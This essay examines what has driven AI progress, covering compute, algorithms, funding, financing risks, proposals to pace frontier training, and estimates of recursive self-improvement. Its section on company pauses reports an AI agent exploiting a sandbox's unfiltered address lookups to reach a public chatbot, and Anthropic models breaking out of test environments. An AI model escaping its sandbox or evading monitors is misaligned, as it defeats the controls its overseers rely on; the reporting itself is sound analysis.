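The falling cost of training GPT-2 shows the separate effects more clearly. Training the largest version cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes about a factor of ten to cheaper hardware and a factor of three to better data, repeated less often. That leaves a factor of a little over two for software that made fuller use of the chips. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for slightly more than half of the fall in cost, though Gundlach warns that some of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of four.

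### Why the shares can mislead

If the factors behind AI progress depend on each other, the percentage credited to each one changes with the order in which they are counted, even though percentages suggest that each contributed separately.

A hypothetical old model scores 10 points. A hundred times more compute would raise its score to 20, and a new algorithm would raise it to 12. Together they would raise it to 40. Compute gets credit for 10 of the 30 added points if it is counted first and 28 if it is counted second, with the rest credited to the algorithm.

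Ho and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over the possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value. In the example, compute would get 19 points and the algorithm 11. For real models, they attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms. The share for scale rose over time. It was 59 percent between a recurrent network from 2012 and one from 2016, but 93 percent between an early transformer and GPT-3.

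Averaging gives both factors equal treatment, but it can't show how much progress either would have produced alone. Ho and colleagues warn that researchers usually introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimated trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2014 to 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near that size.

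### Algorithms that need scale to pay off

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

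They then added other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total came to about 76, still almost 300 times too small.

The researchers found a likely explanation when they trained models of many sizes. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the most common recurrent networks of the 2010s. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

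This happens when loss falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Leaving out the loss that no model can remove, the two curves are

LSTM loss = a / C^p and transformer loss = b / C^q

where C is compute, a and b are constants, and q is larger than p. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

(a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

Because q/p is greater than one, this factor grows with compute. If q/p were 1.25, for example, every 10,000-fold increase in compute would make the transformer's advantage ten times larger.

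Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text, as in DeepMind's Chinchilla, contributed 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of the gain came from the first two changes, both of which become more valuable with scale.

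A developer needed money to get most of the benefit of better algorithms. For a developer using 10^16 operations, progress in algorithms over the whole period may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from a decade of better hardware. The same published ideas brought a gain of thousands-fold to a company with a large cluster.

This also means that part of the 41 percent that the growth accounts credit to algorithms may be an effect of spending. If a company keeps using the same transformer for three years and only buys more chips, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows every year without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would appear to become 63 percent more efficient a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers would stay at a factor of two.

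It would be misleading to credit even the progress that came from more computing power to money alone, because without the transformer the same chips would have produced much weaker models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so capability depends on whichever of the two is scarcer. If a laboratory has algorithms good enough for level 10 but compute for only level 6, buying more chips will raise its level and improving its algorithms won't, while the opposite is true if the numbers are reversed. In this case, it makes sense to ask which of the two is the bottleneck, but not what share of the progress came from each.

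The experiments have serious limits. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM curve had to be extrapolated across about five powers of ten to reach the scale of 2023 training runs. Ho discusses an extrapolation to 10^23 operations that gives a total gain of more than 20,000 instead of 3,360. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data or anything invented after 2023.

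Ho adds that in the year before February 2026, models became more capable without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain this improvement, but gains that depend on scale can't. The modest training runs at Anthropic and Magic are evidence for the same conclusion.

### What AI researchers thought

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In one question, they estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs: funding, the falling cost of computing, researchers' effort, work on training datasets, and progress in algorithms.

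Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress the most. Less effort by researchers and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least, with funding and datasets in between. The differences were fairly small, however, and on average respondents expected a substantial loss of progress from halving any of the five. Grace and colleagues concluded that these small differences are evidence against the popular view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

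Opinions about each input varied widely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because so many answered either that halving an input would have made no difference or that it would have prevented all progress. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part.

Another difficulty is that "half" meant different things for different inputs. For funding, it meant a budget that is always half as large. For computing costs, it meant prices falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold fall would become tenfold. At the growth rates in the rough account above, halving every training budget for ten years would leave developers only about three months behind. Halving the fall in computing costs would leave them eight months behind, and halving progress in algorithms would leave them two years behind.

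The researchers ranked algorithms near the bottom, but in this calculation they come out far above the other two. Respondents may have thought that people would have found other ways forward, or that money also pays for researchers and data. Funding overlaps with every other item on the list, so it is better not to read the answers as shares of a total.

### Paying for people as well as machines

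Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied about five decades of AI research with a formula that economists often use for whole industries:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, K is the computing power available in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is their productivity. The exponents are elasticities, so one percent more computing power raises output by 0.2 percent, and one percent more staff raises it by 0.8 percent.

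If staff and productivity stay the same, output doubles only when computing power rises 32-fold, because 32^0.2 = 2. Computing power doubles roughly every two years, so a 32-fold rise takes about ten years. The numbers of AI papers and patents have also doubled about every ten years. Scores on AI benchmarks have improved faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years on an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing probably rose during that period, a change their formula doesn't include.

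One paper concludes that computing was the main driver of progress because it grew so much, but that people matter more than is usually assumed. In its formula, doubling computing power raises output by 15 percent, while doubling the staff raises it by 74 percent.

The 0.2 and 0.8 come from American research and development firms in general, not from observing AI research. Employees receive about 80 percent of the value these firms produce, and Douglas and Verstyuk assume that pay reflects what each input contributes. Leading AI developers now spend far more on computing than on salaries, so the same method would give computing a much larger share at those companies.

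More human effort also costs money, since somebody has to pay the researchers. But a company can order more chips for next year, while a student takes many years to become an experienced researcher. A company with unlimited money can hire its rivals' staff at once, but that barely increases the total number of people who know how to do the work.

### When the money ran out

If funding drives progress, progress should falter when funding dries up. That has happened twice, in periods that became known as AI winters.

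The first round of funding cuts began with machine translation. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that it was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and American agencies largely stopped paying for it. A 1969 law then limited the Defense Department to funding research with a direct military use. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill was so critical of AI research that the government stopped funding it at most universities. The US defence research agency DARPA also funded a five-year programme on speech recognition. By 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's entry, Harpy, could understand sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but DARPA declined to fund the next stage.

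Research continued wherever somebody else would pay for it. IBM developed statistical speech recognition throughout the 1970s. American health agencies funded MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. Kunihiko Fukushima, working at the research laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster, designed a neural network that influenced LeCun's cheque reader.

Many of the ideas had to wait for cheaper computers. James Baker built a statistical speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon in the mid-1970s, but Dragon Systems, the company he later co-founded, didn't sell a program for dictating to a home computer at normal speaking speed until 1997. More research money in 1976 might have improved the method, but it couldn't have given customers the computers of the 1990s.

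The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Many companies ran them on expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. DARPA cut back its AI research around the same time, and Japan ended its Fifth Generation computer project in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

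Work again continued elsewhere. AT&T supported LeCun's neural networks at Bell Labs, and IBM paid for early work on statistical translation. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues later used as their baseline. Google began using LSTMs for voice search about 18 years later, when it had the data and the chips to train them.

Douglas and Verstyuk say in a footnote that neither AI winter stands out in their results. But their computing and employment figures from before 2000 are ten years apart, so they could easily miss a slump of five or six years. Papers and patents are also poor measures of what AI systems could do.

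The AI winters show that AI research could survive deep funding cuts, but they don't show what would happen without money for computing. Offices, banks and families kept buying computers, and video game players paid for the development of GPUs, so AI researchers got faster machines every few years with largely other people's money.

A similar collapse in funding would do more damage now, because AI developers have become some of the chip industry's most important customers. Douglas and Verstyuk found that Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 1 percent of all US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3 percent in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022, before the biggest AI orders began. If AI companies stopped buying, chip makers would have much less money and incentive to develop the next generation of chips.

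### Progress also brings in money

Funding for AI has often followed a success. Google bought the three-person company behind the 2012 image-recognition victory within months of the win. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

Part of the 46 percent that the rough account credits to spending is a result of earlier progress. A better model attracts customers and investors, their money pays for a larger training run, and that run produces an even better model. Growth accounting can measure how much money went in, but it can't show why investors provided it.

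Some of the money came well before the results. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when the company had almost nothing to sell. OpenAI's investors were betting on a trend they had seen only in much smaller models. Without that bet, the cycle of investment and progress might have started years later.

AI progress can finance itself only if sales keep up with the cost of the next model. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and a company spends $1 billion on this year's model, next year's will cost $3.5 billion. The company would have to earn that much from this year's model after paying for the computers that run it, the research staff and the experiments. If it has $2 billion left, outsiders must supply the other $1.5 billion, which they will do only if they expect later models to earn much more.

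### How much of the spending rests on expectations

In 2025, spending far exceeded sales. OpenAI and Anthropic together had sales of less than $20 billion, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested about $400 billion in data centres, equipment and other long-lasting assets. Not all of that was for AI, and the four companies also earned money from their own AI products. But even if only half the $400 billion went on AI equipment with a useful life of five years, they would need $40 billion a year to recover the cost, before paying for electricity or staff.

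In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion. Altman expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and the plan depended on growth of roughly that size.

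AI companies' sales have grown several-fold since then, but so has the borrowing. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing has made the world's financial system more vulnerable. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the previous year's figure and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry as a whole, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the governments of some large, rich countries.

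Bonds are only part of what these companies may have to pay. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the total potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion. That figure includes existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. It is not an estimate of losses, and it should not be compared directly with one year's sales, because many of the payments fall due over several years.

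The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. The deal may still turn out well if the AI company later finds enough customers. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses both its investment and a major buyer.

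Company accounts don't separate spending that current AI sales justify from spending that relies on future sales, so nobody can give an exact share. In the 2025 figures, spending that relied on future sales was clearly most of the total. The large cloud companies could cover the gap with their huge profits from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. Their growing use of debt makes them more dependent on lenders' confidence. According to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*'s report on the Bank's warning, share prices still looked high by some measures, even after a sharp fall, and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits that investors expect from AI.

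If investors lost that confidence, the chips already in data centres would keep working, as fibre-optic cables did after the telecoms crash of 2001. Internet companies used those cables cheaply for many years, but AI chips go out of date much faster, so researchers would benefit from low prices for only a few years.

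## Can companies and governments choose the pace?

Investors supply the money for larger models, but executives decide whether to train them, and governments decide whether to allow it. According to one old argument, these decisions make little difference, because a company or country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Scholars call this kind of view technological determinism.

*On Technological Determinism*, a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, proposes that competition limits how freely states and firms can reject a technology. They can turn down a useful one, but those that do tend to lose territory, customers and money to rivals that use it, unless they see the danger in time and copy them. In the long run the survivors all use the technology, whatever most people wanted. Japan's rulers, for example, restricted foreign trade and travel for more than two centuries,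 until American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. Within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy.

In Dafoe's account, how much people can choose depends on the scale. A single laboratory can do much as it likes for a year, but competition narrows what the whole world can do over a century. Competition puts those who hold back alone at a disadvantage, so it loses its force if all the competitors hold back together.

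Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion if both take their time. If only one races, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $3 billion. If both race, they earn $6 billion each. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither raced than if both did. To slow down together, they need an agreement that somebody can enforce.

States do seem to respond to this kind of pressure. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over about 200 years, countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion by better-equipped rivals. But states get most of their technology from abroad, so the finding doesn't show that rivalry speeds up invention.

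The essay *No True Scotland* gives examples of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different ways, and argues that technology could have taken more paths than people assume. But those societies often had little contact with each other, whereas AI companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

### Two technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who fear dangerous AI should at least consider trying to stop others from building it, instead of racing to build a safe version first. Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For instance, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

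Grace also questioned whether AI companies really face the choice in the example above. Suppose racing carries a risk of disaster that costs the racer $5 billion on average. If the rival holds back, a company would earn $9 billion by racing and $10 billion by holding back. If the rival races, it would earn $1 billion by racing and $3 billion by holding back. Holding back is now the better choice in both cases, so the company doesn't need an agreement with its rival to do it. But the company will only see it that way if it believes in the risk and counts it as its own loss.

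Genetic engineering offers a well-documented case of delay. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

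The rules slowed some teams more than others. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria. The guidelines allowed this only under the strictest containment, so the team flew to a British military laboratory to do it. The start-up Genentech used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which faced much lighter restrictions, and produced human insulin first. So the scientists chose to slow down, but only for a few years, and a competitor found a way around the rules that followed. Slowing down was also easier because few laboratories could do the work in 1974 and most of the American ones depended on the same public funder.

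President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections that could have detected this. Yet the United States did not suffer the fate that the determinist argument predicts, because it still had nuclear weapons and gained little from having biological ones as well.

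A list of abandoned technologies can mislead in the same way as a list of inventions that met a need. People may have dropped some of those technologies because they weren't very useful, which makes restraint look easier than it is. AI is harder to restrain than those technologies because companies can sell it to almost anyone and armies want it too.

### A company slowing itself

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes a much larger stoppage in September. On 20 September an AI agent was working on a search task in a sandbox, a closed-off training environment. The sandbox did not properly filter requests to the internet's address system, and the agent used this gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's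 monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service it sells to software developers carried on as normal. The pause ended on 1 October, but instead of restarting the training run in which the incident happened, OpenAI planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on its task. Later that month, it announced that it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

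Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article from The Rupture Brief). Any loss of progress was too small to show up in measures of capability. Even if both pauses had stopped all progress at the company, it would have lost 25 days, or about one point on the ECI at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

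Moonshot tried to hold back one ability instead of the whole model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Much of what a model needs for hacking, such as understanding how software works, also makes it good at ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. The company later released the model's weights, so other people can train it on the missing material.

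### A company slowing everyone else

If one company stops, the best available AI gets delayed only until the next company catches up:

delay to the frontier ≤ the shorter of (length of the pause, lead over the next company)

A company that is three months ahead and stops for a year can delay the frontier by at most three months if its rivals don't slow down too. OpenAI had almost no lead to give up. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, GPT-6.2 Astra is three points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

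Anthropic held back some of its work after finding that its models had broken out of outside companies' test environments three times in more than 141,000 recorded runs. 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze the settings of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. But the company was responding to its own incidents, and it kept making progress. 机器之心 lists unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. OpenAI also had a stronger internal model by November.

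A pause can affect competitors by persuading them or alarming governments, though it may be too early to see such effects. A single company could also slow the field by withholding something that others can't easily replace. If the Dutch company ASML stopped selling its machines, which print nearly all of the most advanced chips, chip makers everywhere would have trouble expanding. An AI developer has less such power, although it can make distillation harder by restricting access to its best models. As far as outsiders can tell, no AI developer has yet slowed the whole field by its own decision.

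### Plans for a common pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call.

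Amodei made more detailed proposals in November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He opposes a general pause, but would require companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation takes six months to build and all work on it stops for 90 days, generations would arrive nine months apart. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models.

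On 29 September President Donald Trump published an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

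An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules without slowing the company down. Altman nevertheless cited the accord in November, when OpenAI proposed a real limit on development. Mowshowitz records that Altman argued the companies had already agreed to establish safety standards and that a discussion of perplexity could help.

Pachocki's plan was for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". The milestone for passing the first limit could be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and which Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

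Pachocki also expects new "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761. OpenAI would need less than five months to reach 0.70 from there at its pace since February 2026, compared with almost three years at its earlier pace. If the companies set the limit near that level, they might have very little time to agree on it.

### Ways around a limit on pretraining

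Anthropic responded in December, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report, lists three objections from Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. First, pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Third, companies that can't improve pretraining will put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

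Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when European officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, so pretraining compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers have since found several other ways to improve models. Caputo warned in early 2025 that laws based on the scale of pretraining would fit the technology less well as companies turned to reasoning.

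Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that a simple comparison would therefore place Anthropic much closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that companies could easily adjust for the difference.

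Cheating is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens, might be hard to distinguish from ordinary research.

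Larsen and colleagues also worry that progress could build up unused and that much of it could then arrive at once. Suppose a limit stops companies from improving their pretrained models for a year, but their computing power grows fivefold and their researchers make algorithms three times as efficient. When the limit ends or one company breaks it, the next training run can use 15 times as much effective compute. Spies could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement.

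They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare. They would also prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms. Kaplan wants to keep pretraining loss as one measure, along with the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

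Customers have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back their products. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety.

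Safety rules can also favour large companies without any secret agreement. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits, that would be 0.05 percent of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that sells $50 million. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) makes this objection to big companies writing the rules, and reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding those companies from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

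The effect of a limit depends a good deal on its terms. If it applies only to models above a very high level of capability, small developers can use the time to catch up, reducing the leaders' advantage. But the leaders would also save the money they now spend on outdoing each other. Even executives who sincerely fear the technology would welcome that saving, so their sincerity is a poor test of whether a plan is fair. An independent regulator that sets the limit and checks compliance would answer more of the objection than a private agreement could.

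### Governments acting together

If the United States alone slowed its developers, it could delay progress by no more than its lead over China, which is roughly three months for public models. A single company's lead limits the delay it can cause in the same way. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat, because they would have fewer strong models to distil. The two governments would have to act together to delay progress by several years.

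Companies and governments have not tried to choose the pace of AI progress, so the best evidence comes from other technologies. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Most governments signed a treaty promising not to build them, and international inspectors check their nuclear materials. Countries also had other reasons to hold back, including American military protection and the cost of a weapons programme. The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons, and they went on building better ones for decades.

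As with nuclear materials, few producers can make the best AI chips, and the big data centres that use them are hard to hide from satellites. US export controls also show that a government can restrict the supply of chips to another country's developers, though smuggling and rented chips weaken the effect. Joint limits on training compute therefore look more practical than joint limits on ideas.

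Limits on training compute would weaken with time, however. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. Each tenfold cut in the permitted compute would then delay a given model by roughly two years, unless governments kept lowering the limit or the cut also slowed research on algorithms.

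## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

The estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year covers 2012 to 2023, when people did nearly all AI research themselves. Researchers now hand much of the work to AI. If better models find better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms lead to even better models, progress could speed up without extra money, chips or staff.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues worked out how strong this loop would have to be and estimated how strong it was in 2026.

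### How strong the loop has to be

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. When one effect leads to another, their elasticities multiply. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes a model 2 percent more capable, and a 1 percent increase in capability speeds up research by 0.3 percent. Then a 1 percent improvement in algorithms speeds up research by 0.6 percent.

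In a laboratory that uses no AI, past discoveries can make new ones easier, by providing better tools, or harder, because the easy ideas have already been found. Economists who studied industries from farming to semiconductors found that the elasticity of new discoveries to past ones was well below 1. Those industries needed more and more researchers just to keep growth steady.

Using AI in research adds another effect. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models speed up the search for better algorithms. The two effects add up:

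total elasticity = effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency was growing by 40 percent a year and has since quadrupled, while the laboratory's staff and chips have stayed the same. Its growth rate now depends on the total elasticity:

| Total elasticity | Amount added each year | Growth rate |
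|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles | Falls to 20% |
| 1 | Quadruples | Stays at 40% |
| 1.5 | Rises eightfold | Rises to 80% |

Progress continues but slows below 1, sustains itself at exactly 1, and accelerates on its own above 1. The elasticities can also change, so a laboratory might go above 1 for a year and then drop back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

### Putting numbers on it

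Nobody can measure the total elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combined researchers, AI and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and rearranged the condition for acceleration:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Each year, staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that research effort has also tripled each year. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

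To estimate the capability gain, the paper compares models' ECI scores with their training compute. One percent more compute adds about 0.065 points to the score. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, so 0.065 points is about 6.5 percent more capability. If better algorithms work just like extra compute, this elasticity is 6.5.

That leaves the research gain, and the condition shows how large it would have to be:

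1 × research gain × 6.5 > 1, so research gain > 0.15

Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent a point. Multiplying the three terms gives

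1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

On these figures, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, so AI progress would slow if outside inputs stopped growing. While those inputs do grow, the loop can more than double their effect in this model. Suppose new chips and staff improve algorithms by 10 percent. The resulting better models add another 5.9 percent, then 3.5 percent, and so on, for a total of about 24 percent.

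### How much the answer could change

The 0.59 figure depends heavily on a survey that Cunningham and colleagues themselves think exaggerates. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, there is extremely little evidence on how much the Mythos model sped up research, and it is unclear what kind of gain the survey measures.

Faster engineers also don't speed up all research equally. If a project takes two days of coding and three days of waiting for experiments, coding four times as fast cuts the total from five days to three and a half, a speedup of only 1.4 times. One estimate in the paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour accounts for the same share of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6-fold. The research gain then falls to 3 percent per point and the product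 to about 0.2.

If instead algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed in 2026, while research effort triples, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The product then rises to about 1.2, which is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

The average also may not show a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points raised productivity by about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI's contribution per point is probably increasing. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools rose 100-fold in six months. That rise shows how much the company now relies on these tools, but it also means research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research.

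The calculation therefore can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, though its central estimate is well short of one.

### The loop through sales and chips

The 0.59 figure excludes the effect of chips and data that companies buy with revenue from better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this effect adds to that of the research loop, so it would need to contribute more than 0.41 to bring the total above 1.

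Suppose each ECI point raises a company's budget for training chips by 7 percent. This route alone would add 0.07 × 6.5 ≈ 0.46, for a total of 1.05. The 7 percent is plausible. AI companies' sales have grown about threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. If better models caused all the growth in sales, each point would raise sales by about 8 percent. Better models probably caused only part of it, since customers also find new uses for existing models.

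*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise describes sales and compute as a flywheel. But this kind of acceleration would be self-financing rather than self-sustaining, because customers, chip makers and electricity companies would have to provide more each year. It would also be slower than the research loop, because a company can switch its researchers to a new model in a day, while a data centre takes much longer to build and may never open. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

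### Where the loop could weaken

AI can help much more with some parts of research than with others. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts one of them to 5 units. The run now takes 55 units instead of 100. Cutting that part to zero would save only another 5, because the other part would still use 50.

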